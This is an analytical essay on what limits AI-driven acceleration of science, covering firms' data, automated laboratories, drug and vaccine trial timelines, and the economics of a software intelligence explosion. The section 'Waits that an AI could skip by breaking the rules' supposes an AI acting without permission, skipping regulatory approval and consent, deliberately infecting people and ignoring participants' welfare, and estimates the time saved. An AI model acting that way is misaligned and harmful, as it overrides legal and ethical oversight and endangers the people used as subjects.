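Firms might also refuse for strategic reasons, which Forethought illustrates with an imaginary sandwich industry. Three firms, which make the bread, the butter and the cheese, each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the third firm would control the missing ingredient and could take $4 of that. At least one firm would get no more than $3 from a deal among all three, so it could earn more by holding out. A contract that took effect only if all three signed would remove this incentive. Without one, holding out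 could delay a deal that would benefit them all.

An AI company could hire the workers itself instead of going through the firms. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. At that rate, 1,000 people working full time for four months would cost around $100 million. Companies that already spend billions a year on outside data could afford this for a valuable job, though perhaps not for a thousand different jobs at once. The hired experts would also be doing exercises, without the firm's real customers and colleagues. Competition may do more to persuade reluctant firms, because a firm that refuses to use AI could lose business to one that uses it. Government departments face much less of this pressure.

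### Results that arrive after the cameras stop

Even with every firm's consent, four months of recording can't include results that take longer than four months. If people make decisions at a steady rate, the share whose results arrive during the recording is

1 − (delay / length of recording),

or zero if the delay is longer than the recording.

| Time until the result is known | Share of results captured in four months |
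|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 75% |
| 3 months | 25% |
| 4 months or more | 0% |

The number of people doesn't appear in the formula. Recording a thousand customer-service workers would produce a huge number of complete examples, since most complaints are settled within days, but recording a thousand executives choosing where to build factories would produce none until the results of their choices were known. In the terms used for laboratories, recording more people increases throughput but leaves latency unchanged.

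Early signs can stand in for some late results. A factory's costs in its first month can help predict how it will do over its first decade, but someone has to have checked how reliable such predictions are. The AI could also study past decisions whose results are known. Company records going back decades contain far more of these than any executive has seen, although they often leave out why people chose as they did.

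Human executives face the same delay. Someone whose decisions take ten years to play out sees few results in a 40-year career, so they learn much of the job in other ways. An AI could therefore match such a person without waiting ten years for its own results. To do much better, it would have to wait too, unless the old records contained the answer.

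## Automated laboratories: running more experiments, faster

The waits in laboratory science often include preparation and queues that robots can shorten, although nobody can speed up the wait for a factory to reach its tenth year. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice. How much time this saves depends on what improves. A laboratory can run more experiments in a given time without getting any single result sooner, and even if it also gets each result sooner, it may need as many rounds of experiments as before.

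### How the loop works

Ada is a robotic platform for making thin films of a material common in one type of solar cell. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes its cycle, which goes roughly like this:

1. A robot mixes the ingredients into an ink.
2. It spins the ink into a thin film and heats it.
3. Instruments photograph the film and measure how it absorbs light and conducts electricity.
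4. Software turns the measurements into a score for how easily charge moves through the film.
5. An algorithm picks the next recipe, and the cycle starts again.

The last step uses Bayesian optimisation. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untested recipe, the model gives a predicted score, m, and an uncertainty, s, which is usually larger for recipes unlike anything the laboratory has tried. One common rule is to test the recipe with the highest value of

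m + k × s,

where k sets how much weight to put on exploring. Suppose the best film so far scores 70. Recipe A is a small variation on it, with a predicted score of 72 and an uncertainty of 1. Recipe B is very different, with a predicted score of 65 and an uncertainty of 10. If k is 0, the algorithm picks A. If k is 1, A gets 73 and B gets 75, so it picks B. That film will probably be worse than A, but it could be much better, and either result improves the model in a region where it knew little.

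Sometimes the goal is to learn which conditions work rather than to find the single best one. Berkeley Lab (2025) describes AutoBot, which picks the experiments that should reveal the most about how four settings affect a film's quality. It found that good films can form at a relative humidity of 5 to 25 per cent if the other three settings are right, so a factory wouldn't need strict humidity control.

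Choosing tests this way can greatly reduce the number needed. Clio, a robotic system for testing battery fluids, found ones that allow fast charging six times faster than a random search, according to *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence*. But random search is a weak baseline. It would be an agent with β = 0 in Luuk's simulation, and any working chemist would do better.

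### Thirty thousand mixtures in six rounds

The largest test of a language model in this role is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company with a robotic laboratory that customers run remotely. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 tried to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the machinery of broken-open cells, mixed with DNA, salts and energy sources. The best mixture is hard to guess because the ingredients affect one another.

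GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. Each plastic plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. The test protein glows, so an instrument could measure how much each mixture had produced.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had only its general knowledge |
| 2 | 32 | It had the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Staff began adding ingredients it had suggested |
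| 4 | 48 | Staff improved the DNA and cell extract, and gave GPT-5 web access, analysis tools and the paper with the record to beat |
| 5 | 62 | Much the same approach as round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | Staff selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against experts' criteria |

The rounds covered 29,527 mixtures in six months. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698. It also produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. These costs include the ingredients but not the robots or staff. Peer reviewers had not checked the work when WKNO's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) appeared in June.

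GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the saving. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the record mixture's cost, and Ginkgo's standard procedure used less of both. Judging by the published figures, this accounts for roughly four-fifths of the saving per litre. GPT-5 found mixtures that produced more protein with less of the expensive ingredients, though the staff's better extract and DNA helped with that too.

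The gain in throughput is much clearer. Most plates had to incubate for 20 hours, so testing 29,527 mixtures one after another would have taken about 67 years. The robots did not shorten incubation, but if all the plates in a round had incubated together, six rounds would have needed only five days of it. The other 97 per cent of the six months went on tasks such as filling and measuring plates, buying new ingredients and improving the procedure. More robots and shorter pauses between rounds could reduce most of that time.

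It's harder to tell whether GPT-5 reduced the number of rounds. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with a random search or a standard algorithm, and the big improvement in round 4 came after staff had changed several things at once. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a summary of an interview with Ginkgo's head, Jason Kelly, attributes the success to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across many hypotheses, not to superior intelligence. There is some evidence of useful reasoning, though, because GPT-5 suggested several of the ingredients behind the previous record before anyone had shown it the paper reporting that record.

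OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result applies to one protein and one production system. When the team used one of the leading mixtures to make 12 other proteins, a standard test clearly detected six, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### Droplets, DNA and yeast

PoLARIS, a system at North Carolina State University that makes lead-free light-emitting crystals, instead runs small tests in quick succession. Each recipe forms a tiny droplet. Instruments measure the droplet's brightness as it flows past, and software then adjusts the ingredients, temperature or reaction time. The university's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* reports 120 experiments in a single run, or one every six minutes on average. Perovskite-Info's *AI-driven microfluidic platform accelerates discovery of bright lead-free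 perovskite nanoplatelets* puts the number of possible recipes in the billions.

This does cut latency, so the system can change course many times in a night, whereas GPT-5 could do so only five times in six months. It works because the crystals' brightness can be measured immediately, but testing a droplet can't show whether they will survive years of use in a device. People also chose PoLARIS's starting materials and goal. In medicine, making samples has become even faster. One machine in *Autonomous Nanomedicine* can produce about 1,000 different formulations of drug-carrying particles an hour, but finding out what each one does in a living body takes far longer.

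AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles a much longer chain of work. Its AI agents search the literature, choose chemicals, plan the procedure, write code for more than 20 kinds of instruments and analyse the results. In November 2026, the team reported in *Nature* that the system had stored digital data in DNA and read it back without errors. The full cycle took about 200 hours. Nakamura (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, puts the number of instrument operations at 11,382, or nearly one a minute. People restocked supplies and maintained the machines.

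Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) says that AutoDNA completed several procedures run together 3.2 times faster. If the gain came from using otherwise idle instruments, it is mainly in throughput, and a single procedure might finish no sooner. The chemistry also limits speed, because the letters of a DNA strand have to be added in order. But AutoDNA does reduce the work of setting up a new experiment, whereas in the protein project Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' procedures themselves.

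A team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tried to make better use of each result. Its software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, the researchers chose to test hypotheses about five of the amino acids. One was that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid. The experiment didn't support it, but the software used the chemical measurements to identify another substance to test, aminoadipate. In the next test, growth in the acid improved by about 7 per cent for each additional unit of aminoadipate.

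The system also stores negative results. When the software generated the hypothesis that another amino acid, proline, might protect against formic acid, the team didn't need to run a new experiment, because they had used proline as a control and the database already held measurements that contradicted the idea. The system therefore reduced the number of rounds needed, though nobody has measured by how much. The yeast still had to grow, and people still had to carry plates between machines.

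### A-Lab and the problem of checking

In 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted, in 17 days. A robot mixed and baked each powder, and software then identified it from the pattern of X-rays it scattered.

A group of chemists including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London re-examined the results and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the software had made serious errors in reading the X-ray patterns, and argued that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds. The predicted structures had different metal atoms in fixed positions, but in the known compounds those atoms are mixed at random. *Sustainable Materials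 Design* gives a lower count of 36 successes from 57 targets.

The robots had produced samples faster than anyone could reliably identify them. Misreading a result does more harm in a closed loop, because it also affects the choice of later experiments. But the critics found most of the problems by studying data that A-Lab had already collected. Better analysis could have caught them without more experiments, so the bottleneck here was largely thinking.

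### Skills that nobody has written down

Robots do best with work that people have already standardized, but much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research, in fields from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. One example is knowing by touch whether a delicate fuel capsule is sitting correctly in the tool that holds it. Neither text nor video records how the capsule feels.

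The interviewees also thought some procedures, such as implanting sensors in rodents' brains, were too risky to trust to an AI that makes mistakes. Some worked in places where it was hard to use AI, such as clean rooms. Most wanted help with memory, records and chores rather than a replacement. There were 12 interviewees, and most had chatbots in mind, so their views are better evidence about present working conditions than about what a robot with good touch sensors could learn.

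Engineers can sometimes redesign a task so that it no longer needs the skill. Ginkgo's robots move tiny drops of liquid with sound waves, which nobody does by hand. But this created new practical problems. In round 1, identical mixtures on the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40 per cent, according to GPT-5's laboratory notebook. Staff tested the liquids by hand and changed several of the stock solutions, which reduced the typical variation to 17 per cent.

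An AI without robots could try to work through people, including people with little training. Hong and colleagues tested part of this idea in a randomised trial reported in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five) in the other group.

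So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't detect a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and on one of them 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent without AI. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models may help people learn more. Still, nearly everyone in both groups failed to finish, which suggests that good instructions do little to make up for a lack of practice.

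### If reasoning becomes cheap

DeBardeleben's paper, published in October 2026, assumes that AI can do nearly all the computer-based work of science better and more cheaply than people. He expects a "scarcity inversion", in which hypotheses, code and analysis become plentiful and science is limited by other things that are still scarce. The most obvious of these is access to the physical world. The others are good choices about what to study, reliable checks on what the evidence supports, and institutions that can take responsibility for acting on it.

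He imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 candidates, and simulations narrow them to 40. The programme picks six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to measure two, and proposing more candidates would not change that.

Better thinking could still improve the choice of which two candidates to test. If each has a 5 per cent chance of working, at least one will succeed about one time in ten. If better simulations raise each one's chance to 50 per cent, at least one will succeed three times in four, with the same number of measurements. DeBardeleben considers a version of this objection and replies, correctly, that no model can use a measurement that nobody has made. But AlphaFold has shown that a good model can make many measurements unnecessary.

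The contrast with mathematics supports DeBardeleben's main point. One public table lists the largest known networks of 126 kinds, and a computer can check any new entry. Contributors replaced records 192 times in 2026, up to 7 October. He doesn't claim that AI caused all of this, and older records are incomplete, but none of the work has to wait for an instrument.

The supply of physical tests can grow too. Kelly argues that an ordinary laboratory spends 95 per cent of its money on people, space and equipment, while an automated one could spend 90 per cent on chemicals and get ten times as much data per dollar. Taken literally, his percentages imply an even larger gain. An experiment that costs $100 today would use $5 of chemicals, and if those made up 90 per cent of the new cost, the total would be about $5.60. Ginkgo sells this service, so the estimate needs independent confirmation. At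 that point, cheaper robots could cut the cost by at most another tenth. Further savings would have to come from cheaper mixtures, like the ones GPT-5 was looking for, or from smaller tests, like PoLARIS's droplets.

Some experiments aren't worth automating. Ashu Singhal, the president of the laboratory-software company Benchling, told R&D World that roughly a third of experiments are repetitive enough to automate in-house. He would send another third to outside contractors, and he thinks the rest are one-off jobs that may never repay the cost of automating them. If that last third also takes a third of the time and can't be sped up, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of three. But much of the cost of automating a one-off experiment comes from planning it and programming the machines, and AutoDNA's agents already do some of that. DeBardeleben, too, expects closed-loop laboratories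 to help most where samples, procedures and instruments are standard, and much less in fields that depend on unique observations or very large facilities.

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect physical testing to remain expensive unless someone invests heavily in laboratories and equipment. They point out that costs have moved in both directions. Reading a human genome has become thousands of times cheaper, while developing a new drug has become more expensive, partly because of human trials.

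## Medical trials: results that take years to appear

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses medicine as his main example in attacking what he calls "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age, or how to cure cancer, just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. The necessary data don't exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He accepts that an AI would speed up science and expects good computer models of cells, but he thinks checking such a model takes as long as the process it imitates.

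*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people often miss inventions they already have everything they need to make. The ancient Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, for example, but the first known flight was in 1783. A better mind might need only ten experiments to learn what takes a lesser one a thousand. It could also make experiments smaller and run more of them in parallel, as drug researchers do with a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once.

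The balloon is a good example of a missing idea, but anyone who builds one finds out within minutes whether it rises. Running more, smaller tests raises throughput but doesn't make a cell age faster. The reply also suggests building chemical systems that imitate a cell and run faster, though someone would have to check them against real cells. Kelly therefore has a strong case about how long each experiment takes. He is less convincing about the number of experiments, because he only asserts that the existing literature doesn't contain the answers.

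### A vaccine designed in two days

The COVID-19 vaccines of 2020 show how time is divided between thinking and testing when everyone is in a hurry. The early dates for the vaccine from Moderna, an American company, come from the company's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) and one of its press releases. The later dates come from three reviews, *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19*, *SARS-CoV-2* and *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*.

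| Date in 2020 | What happened | Days since the design was final |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | −2 |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design | 0 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials | 25 |
| 24 February | It ships the batch after testing it | 42 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose (Phase 1) | 63 |
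| 1 May | Moderna announces a deal with the manufacturer Lonza | 109 |
| 29 May | Phase 2 begins, with 600 volunteers | 137 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins, with a target of 30,000 | 196 |
| By 30 December | The vaccine has emergency authorisation in the United States | At most 352 |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of nearly a year. It required far more than two days of thinking, since scientists had already spent years studying related viruses and ways to deliver genetic instructions to cells. But once the sequence was public, making and testing the vaccine took almost all the time.

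The human trials alone took about nine months, partly because later trials had to wait for earlier ones. In slides for US vaccine advisers, Moderna (2020) listed what it needed before Phase 3 could start, including Phase 1 results from after the second dose, a Phase 2 safety report, and animal tests showing that the vaccine protected against the virus and didn't make the disease worse. These earlier tests protected the tens of thousands of people who would receive the vaccine in Phase 3.

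Preparations for manufacturing could start before the trials finished. The Lonza deal, which aimed for up to a billion doses a year, came almost three months before Phase 3 began. Starting early meant that a successful vaccine could reach people sooner, though much of the effort would have been wasted if the vaccine had failed.

### Waiting for 170 infections

The German company BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer saved time by combining Phases 2 and 3 for their own vaccine. According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, the trial had 43,548 volunteers at 152 sites. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo, in two injections 21 days apart. The researchers counted infections that began at least seven days after the second injection. They found 8 among 17,411 vaccinated people and 162 among 17,511 people on the placebo, as *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports. The vaccine's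 efficacy was therefore

1 − (8 / 17,411) / (162 / 17,511) ≈ 0.95.

To get this number, the researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus in daily life. If n unprotected people each have a yearly risk r of infection, the time needed to see C infections is about

T = C / (n × r).

Take a trial that ends after 170 infections, in a place where the yearly risk is 1 per cent. With 17,000 people at risk it takes a year, and with 68,000 it takes three months. (A good vaccine prevents most infections in the vaccinated half, so total enrolment would be about double these figures.) Each volunteer must also get through the 28 days before any infection counts. If everyone receives the first dose on the same day, the totals are:

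| People at risk | Wait for 170 infections (days) | Total with the first 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 365 | 393 |
| 68,000 | 91 | 119 |
| 680,000 | 9 | 37 |
| 6,800,000 | 1 | 29 |

Adding volunteers cannot bring the total below 28 days. Researchers could choose a shorter gap between doses, but the body also needs time to respond. In the Pfizer trial, the vaccine and placebo groups had the same number of cases until about day 10, according to *COVID‐19*.

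Pfizer and BioNTech expanded their trial from a planned 30,000 volunteers to 44,000, as *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* notes, which by this formula cuts the wait by about a third. The pandemic also helped them. *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress* dates the trial's enrolment and first results to between 27 July and 14 November, or 110 days. Each volunteer's infections could count for at most 82 of those days, so the 162 cases in the placebo group imply a yearly risk of at least 4 per cent. In a milder outbreak, the same trial would have taken much longer.

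Enrolling more people helps much less in trials on ageing. Suppose a pill might delay the diseases of old age if people start taking it at 40. Giving it to a million 40-year-olds for a year would show what one year of treatment does to people who rarely have those diseases yet. A trial in 80-year-olds would produce results sooner, because more of them fall ill or die each year, but it would test whether the pill works when people start taking it at 80.

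### Drugs designed with AI

The AI-designed drug closest to approval is probably zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off* calls it an AI-designed molecule. Drug Target Review more carefully calls the method "artificial intelligence-assisted", since the companies Nimbus and Schrödinger also used the structure of the target enzyme and other computer modelling.

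Nimbus already thought the drug was ready for Phase 3 in December 2022, when the Japanese company Takeda agreed to buy it for at least $4 billion (Osborne, 2022, *Takeda's take two in TYK2?*). An earlier trial had enrolled 259 patients, according to Drug Discovery and Development. Three years later, AJMC (2025) reported that the Phase 3 results were successful. In September 2026, Takeda announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted its application for review.

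Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is earlier in development, but AI played a larger part in its discovery. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and AI helped choose both the protein to attack and the molecule to attack it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the first Phase 3 patient received the drug in September 2026, and that the lead investigator estimates three to four years from the start of Phase 3 to approval.

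| Drug | Stage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | From finding the target to choosing a molecule for further testing | About 18 months |
| Rentosertib | From published Phase 2a results to the first Phase 3 patient | 15 months |
| Rentosertib | From the start of Phase 3 to approval | 3 to 4 years, if all goes well |
| Zasocitinib | From being ready for Phase 3 to Phase 3 results | 3 years |
| Zasocitinib | From Phase 3 results to the FDA accepting the application | 9 months |
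| Zasocitinib | From then to the FDA's decision | Due in the first quarter of 2027 |

Biology accounts for only part of these times. Zasocitinib's two main trials measured success 16 weeks after each patient started, about a tenth of the three years. Takeda also followed patients for up to a year to see whether the benefit lasted. It presumably spent much of the rest preparing the trials, recruiting 1,801 people in 21 countries and analysing the results. Better organisation could shorten this work, with or without AI.

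The design work seems to have produced a better drug. In the latest trial, more than 2.5 times as many patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks on zasocitinib as on deucravacitinib, an approved drug that blocks the same enzyme. dpa-AFX's *Takeda's Zasocitinib Shows Superior Skin Clearance In Phase 3 Psoriasis Trial* (2026) reports these figures from Takeda.

### Early markers and other substitutes

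Researchers can sometimes avoid a long wait by measuring something that changes early and predicts the later outcome. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes rentosertib's Phase 2a trial, in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and an early gain may fade. The Phase 3 trial will therefore treat 320 patients for a year, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

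The same small trial produced a much bolder claim, that the drug might reverse biological ageing. An ageing clock is a program that estimates a person's biological age, in this case from proteins in the blood. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) reports that six clocks all gave lower ages for patients on the drug. The largest change came after only four weeks, when some of the clocks estimated one group to be 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected, according to HealthStat.gr's *Ο ιδρυτής της Insilico πιστεύει πως ένα νέο φάρμακο της εταιρείας μπορεί*.

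If the clocks are accurate, a four-week test could partly replace a trial lasting decades. But only 42 patients gave samples for this analysis, and lung fibrosis itself changes the proteins in the blood. A drug that improved only the lungs could lower the clocks' estimates without slowing ageing elsewhere, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether this happened. A trial in healthy volunteers would help, but researchers would still need to show that people whose estimates fall live longer. That would take years, though they would need to do it only once.

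Animals are another substitute, because researchers can infect them deliberately and many species age faster than people. But their diseases may differ from ours. According to the paper on rentosertib's discovery, earlier drug targets for pulmonary fibrosis had failed to produce effective therapies in patients. When a treatment looks promising in animals but does nothing for people, relying on the animal results adds the time spent on a failed human trial.

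One reader of Kelly's essay replied that once researchers have a good digital copy of part of the world, experimenting on the copy *is* thinking. This is a fair objection where the copy is accurate, but a model of the body can't reveal a danger that its makers left out.

Companies can also test many drugs in parallel. Suppose one candidate in ten works and each trial takes two years. Finding a drug that works would take 20 years on average if companies tested candidates one after another. Testing ten at once would take two years and have a 65 per cent chance of including one that works. But parallel trials produce more false successes. If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing a trial by luck, a thousand useless drugs would produce about 50 apparent successes, and researchers would need another round of trials to rule them out.

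### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei accepts much of Kelly's argument about waiting. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he writes that cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human experiments years. He still expects powerful AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

He frames the question in terms of "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a particular task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory that has run out of data may gain little from more thinkers. Amodei thinks the returns in biology are high, for reasons that go roughly like this:

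1. A few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many are new tools, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes.
2. The same small group of people often makes several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments.
3. Many could have come years earlier. He says people had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
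4. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many researchers can work on them at once.
5. A large population of very capable AIs could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

He has in mind AIs that design experiments, direct robots or people to carry them out, and analyse the data. He takes AlphaFold as proof, in a narrow domain, that such gains are possible. But he is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in *one* year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

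The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because some of the 25 years went into finding out what CRISPR does. In the 1980s scientists had seen only some puzzling repeated DNA, and it took experiments, including one published in 2007, to establish that it was part of a bacterial immune system. Amodei's point about independence is also uncertain. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but a longer stretch probably contains longer chains of discoveries that build on one another.

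On clinical trials, Amodei argues that much of the delay comes from drugs that barely work. The arithmetic supports him. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial that compares two success rates needs about

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

patients in each group, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. If a drug raises the rate from 50 to 55 per cent, the trial needs about 1,600 patients per group. If it raises the rate to 80 per cent, about 40 are enough.

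In one of its main trials, zasocitinib cleared or almost cleared the skin of 71 per cent of patients, compared with 11 per cent on the placebo. By the rule of thumb, 11 patients per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But however well the drug works, about 3,000 people must take it to give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. Detecting harm that takes two years to develop also requires two years of follow-up.

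Amodei points out that mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 were approved in nine months, and thinks about two months would have been enough. Nine months matches the time from Moderna's first human dose to its authorisation. Two months after that dose was mid-May 2020, before Phase 2 began, so regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels, animal tests and a small safety trial. If they had judged this vaccine effective, they would have been right, but they couldn't have known that at the time.

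He assumes that a drug could take about a year from start to finish and need only a few tries. At that pace, ten years would allow about ten rounds. Zasocitinib will have taken more than four years to go from being ready for Phase 3 to the FDA's decision, which would allow only two rounds in ten years. So his forecast is easier to believe for laboratory discoveries than for finished treatments, unless trials also become several times faster. For ageing, he hopes better cell and animal models, or simulations, will reduce the need for repeated human trials.

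### Waits that an AI could skip by breaking the rules

An AI acting without permission could avoid the delays that come from law and ethics. It wouldn't have to apply to the FDA or wait for volunteers to consent. Mondaq's *Can Generative AI Help Us Live Longer?* explains that trials of anti-ageing drugs are hard to run because ageing is not considered a diagnosable disease, but that classification wouldn't matter to such an AI.

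For ethical reasons, the vaccine researchers had to wait for natural infections. Someone willing to infect people deliberately could get 170 infections from a few hundred people instead of many thousands. Based on Moderna's times for design and manufacture and Pfizer's dosing schedule, it would take at least about two days to design the vaccine, 25 to make the first batch and 28 from the first dose until infections count. If the infections took another two weeks to appear, the total would be about ten weeks, roughly a fifth of the actual time. This estimate leaves out the safety checks, so the trial would show whether the vaccine works but very little about rare or delayed harm.

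Treating participants ethically can also limit what researchers learn from a trial. After regulators authorised the vaccines, people in the placebo groups were due to be vaccinated too, which ended the long-term comparison between the groups. An AI with no concern for those people could have continued the comparison for years.

An AI that broke the rules on medical trials would still need clinics, staff and a steady supply of human subjects, and hiding all that would be difficult. Breaking the rules also wouldn't make the immune system respond sooner or allow a scarred lung's yearly decline to be measured in a month. It would still take 30 years to see how a treatment started at 40 affects people at 70, unless someone had already found a marker that reliably predicts the effect.

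## AI research: experiments that run on computers

AI research also needs experiments, but they run on computers, so researchers don't have to grow cells or follow patients for years. Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a change to a model's design or training data will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the results. Training a small model may take minutes, but some changes that help a small model don't help a large one. Researchers therefore also run tests closer in size to the models they hope to release, which can use thousands of chips for weeks.

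Experimental compute is the computing power used to test ideas. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of released models (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

A company can often shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips, but those chips can't run anything else in the meantime. If the company has 10,000 chips and each experiment needs 1,000 of them for a week, it can run ten experiments a week, no matter how many AI researchers it has. Better researchers could still choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or learn nearly as much from smaller runs.

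### A loop that could feed itself

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothesised acceleration of AI progress from better algorithms, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would then make the software more efficient still. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this loop could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

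Returns diminish because researchers find the easy improvements first. For example, they can remove duplicated web pages from the training data only once. Economists describe the balance with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research, doubling efficiency doubles the research done per month, and nothing else slows the work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

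| r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most of the estimates are above 1, but most of their uncertainty ranges extend below 1. They come from years when companies were both buying more chips and hiring more researchers, so they can't show what would happen if only the number of researchers grew.

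### What unlimited researchers could add

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with this formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, and α is the weight on computing. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution,

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

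If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

If today's computing (K) and labour (L) are both set at 1 and α is 0.5, Y is also 1. If K then stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the result depends on ρ. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when σ is 0.8. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(K × L), which has no ceiling.

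| σ | ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the rows differ fairly little. For the early part of an explosion, Forethought uses roughly the σ = 1 case and thinks ten times the research labour would triple the pace of software progress. The value of σ matters far more later, when AI labour has grown a thousandfold.

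The ceiling also depends on α. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up around a third of the cost of training models. If computing makes up the rest, and companies divide their budgets sensibly, α is about two-thirds. The ceiling at σ = 0.8 is then about 5 instead of 16.

### Two answers from the same companies

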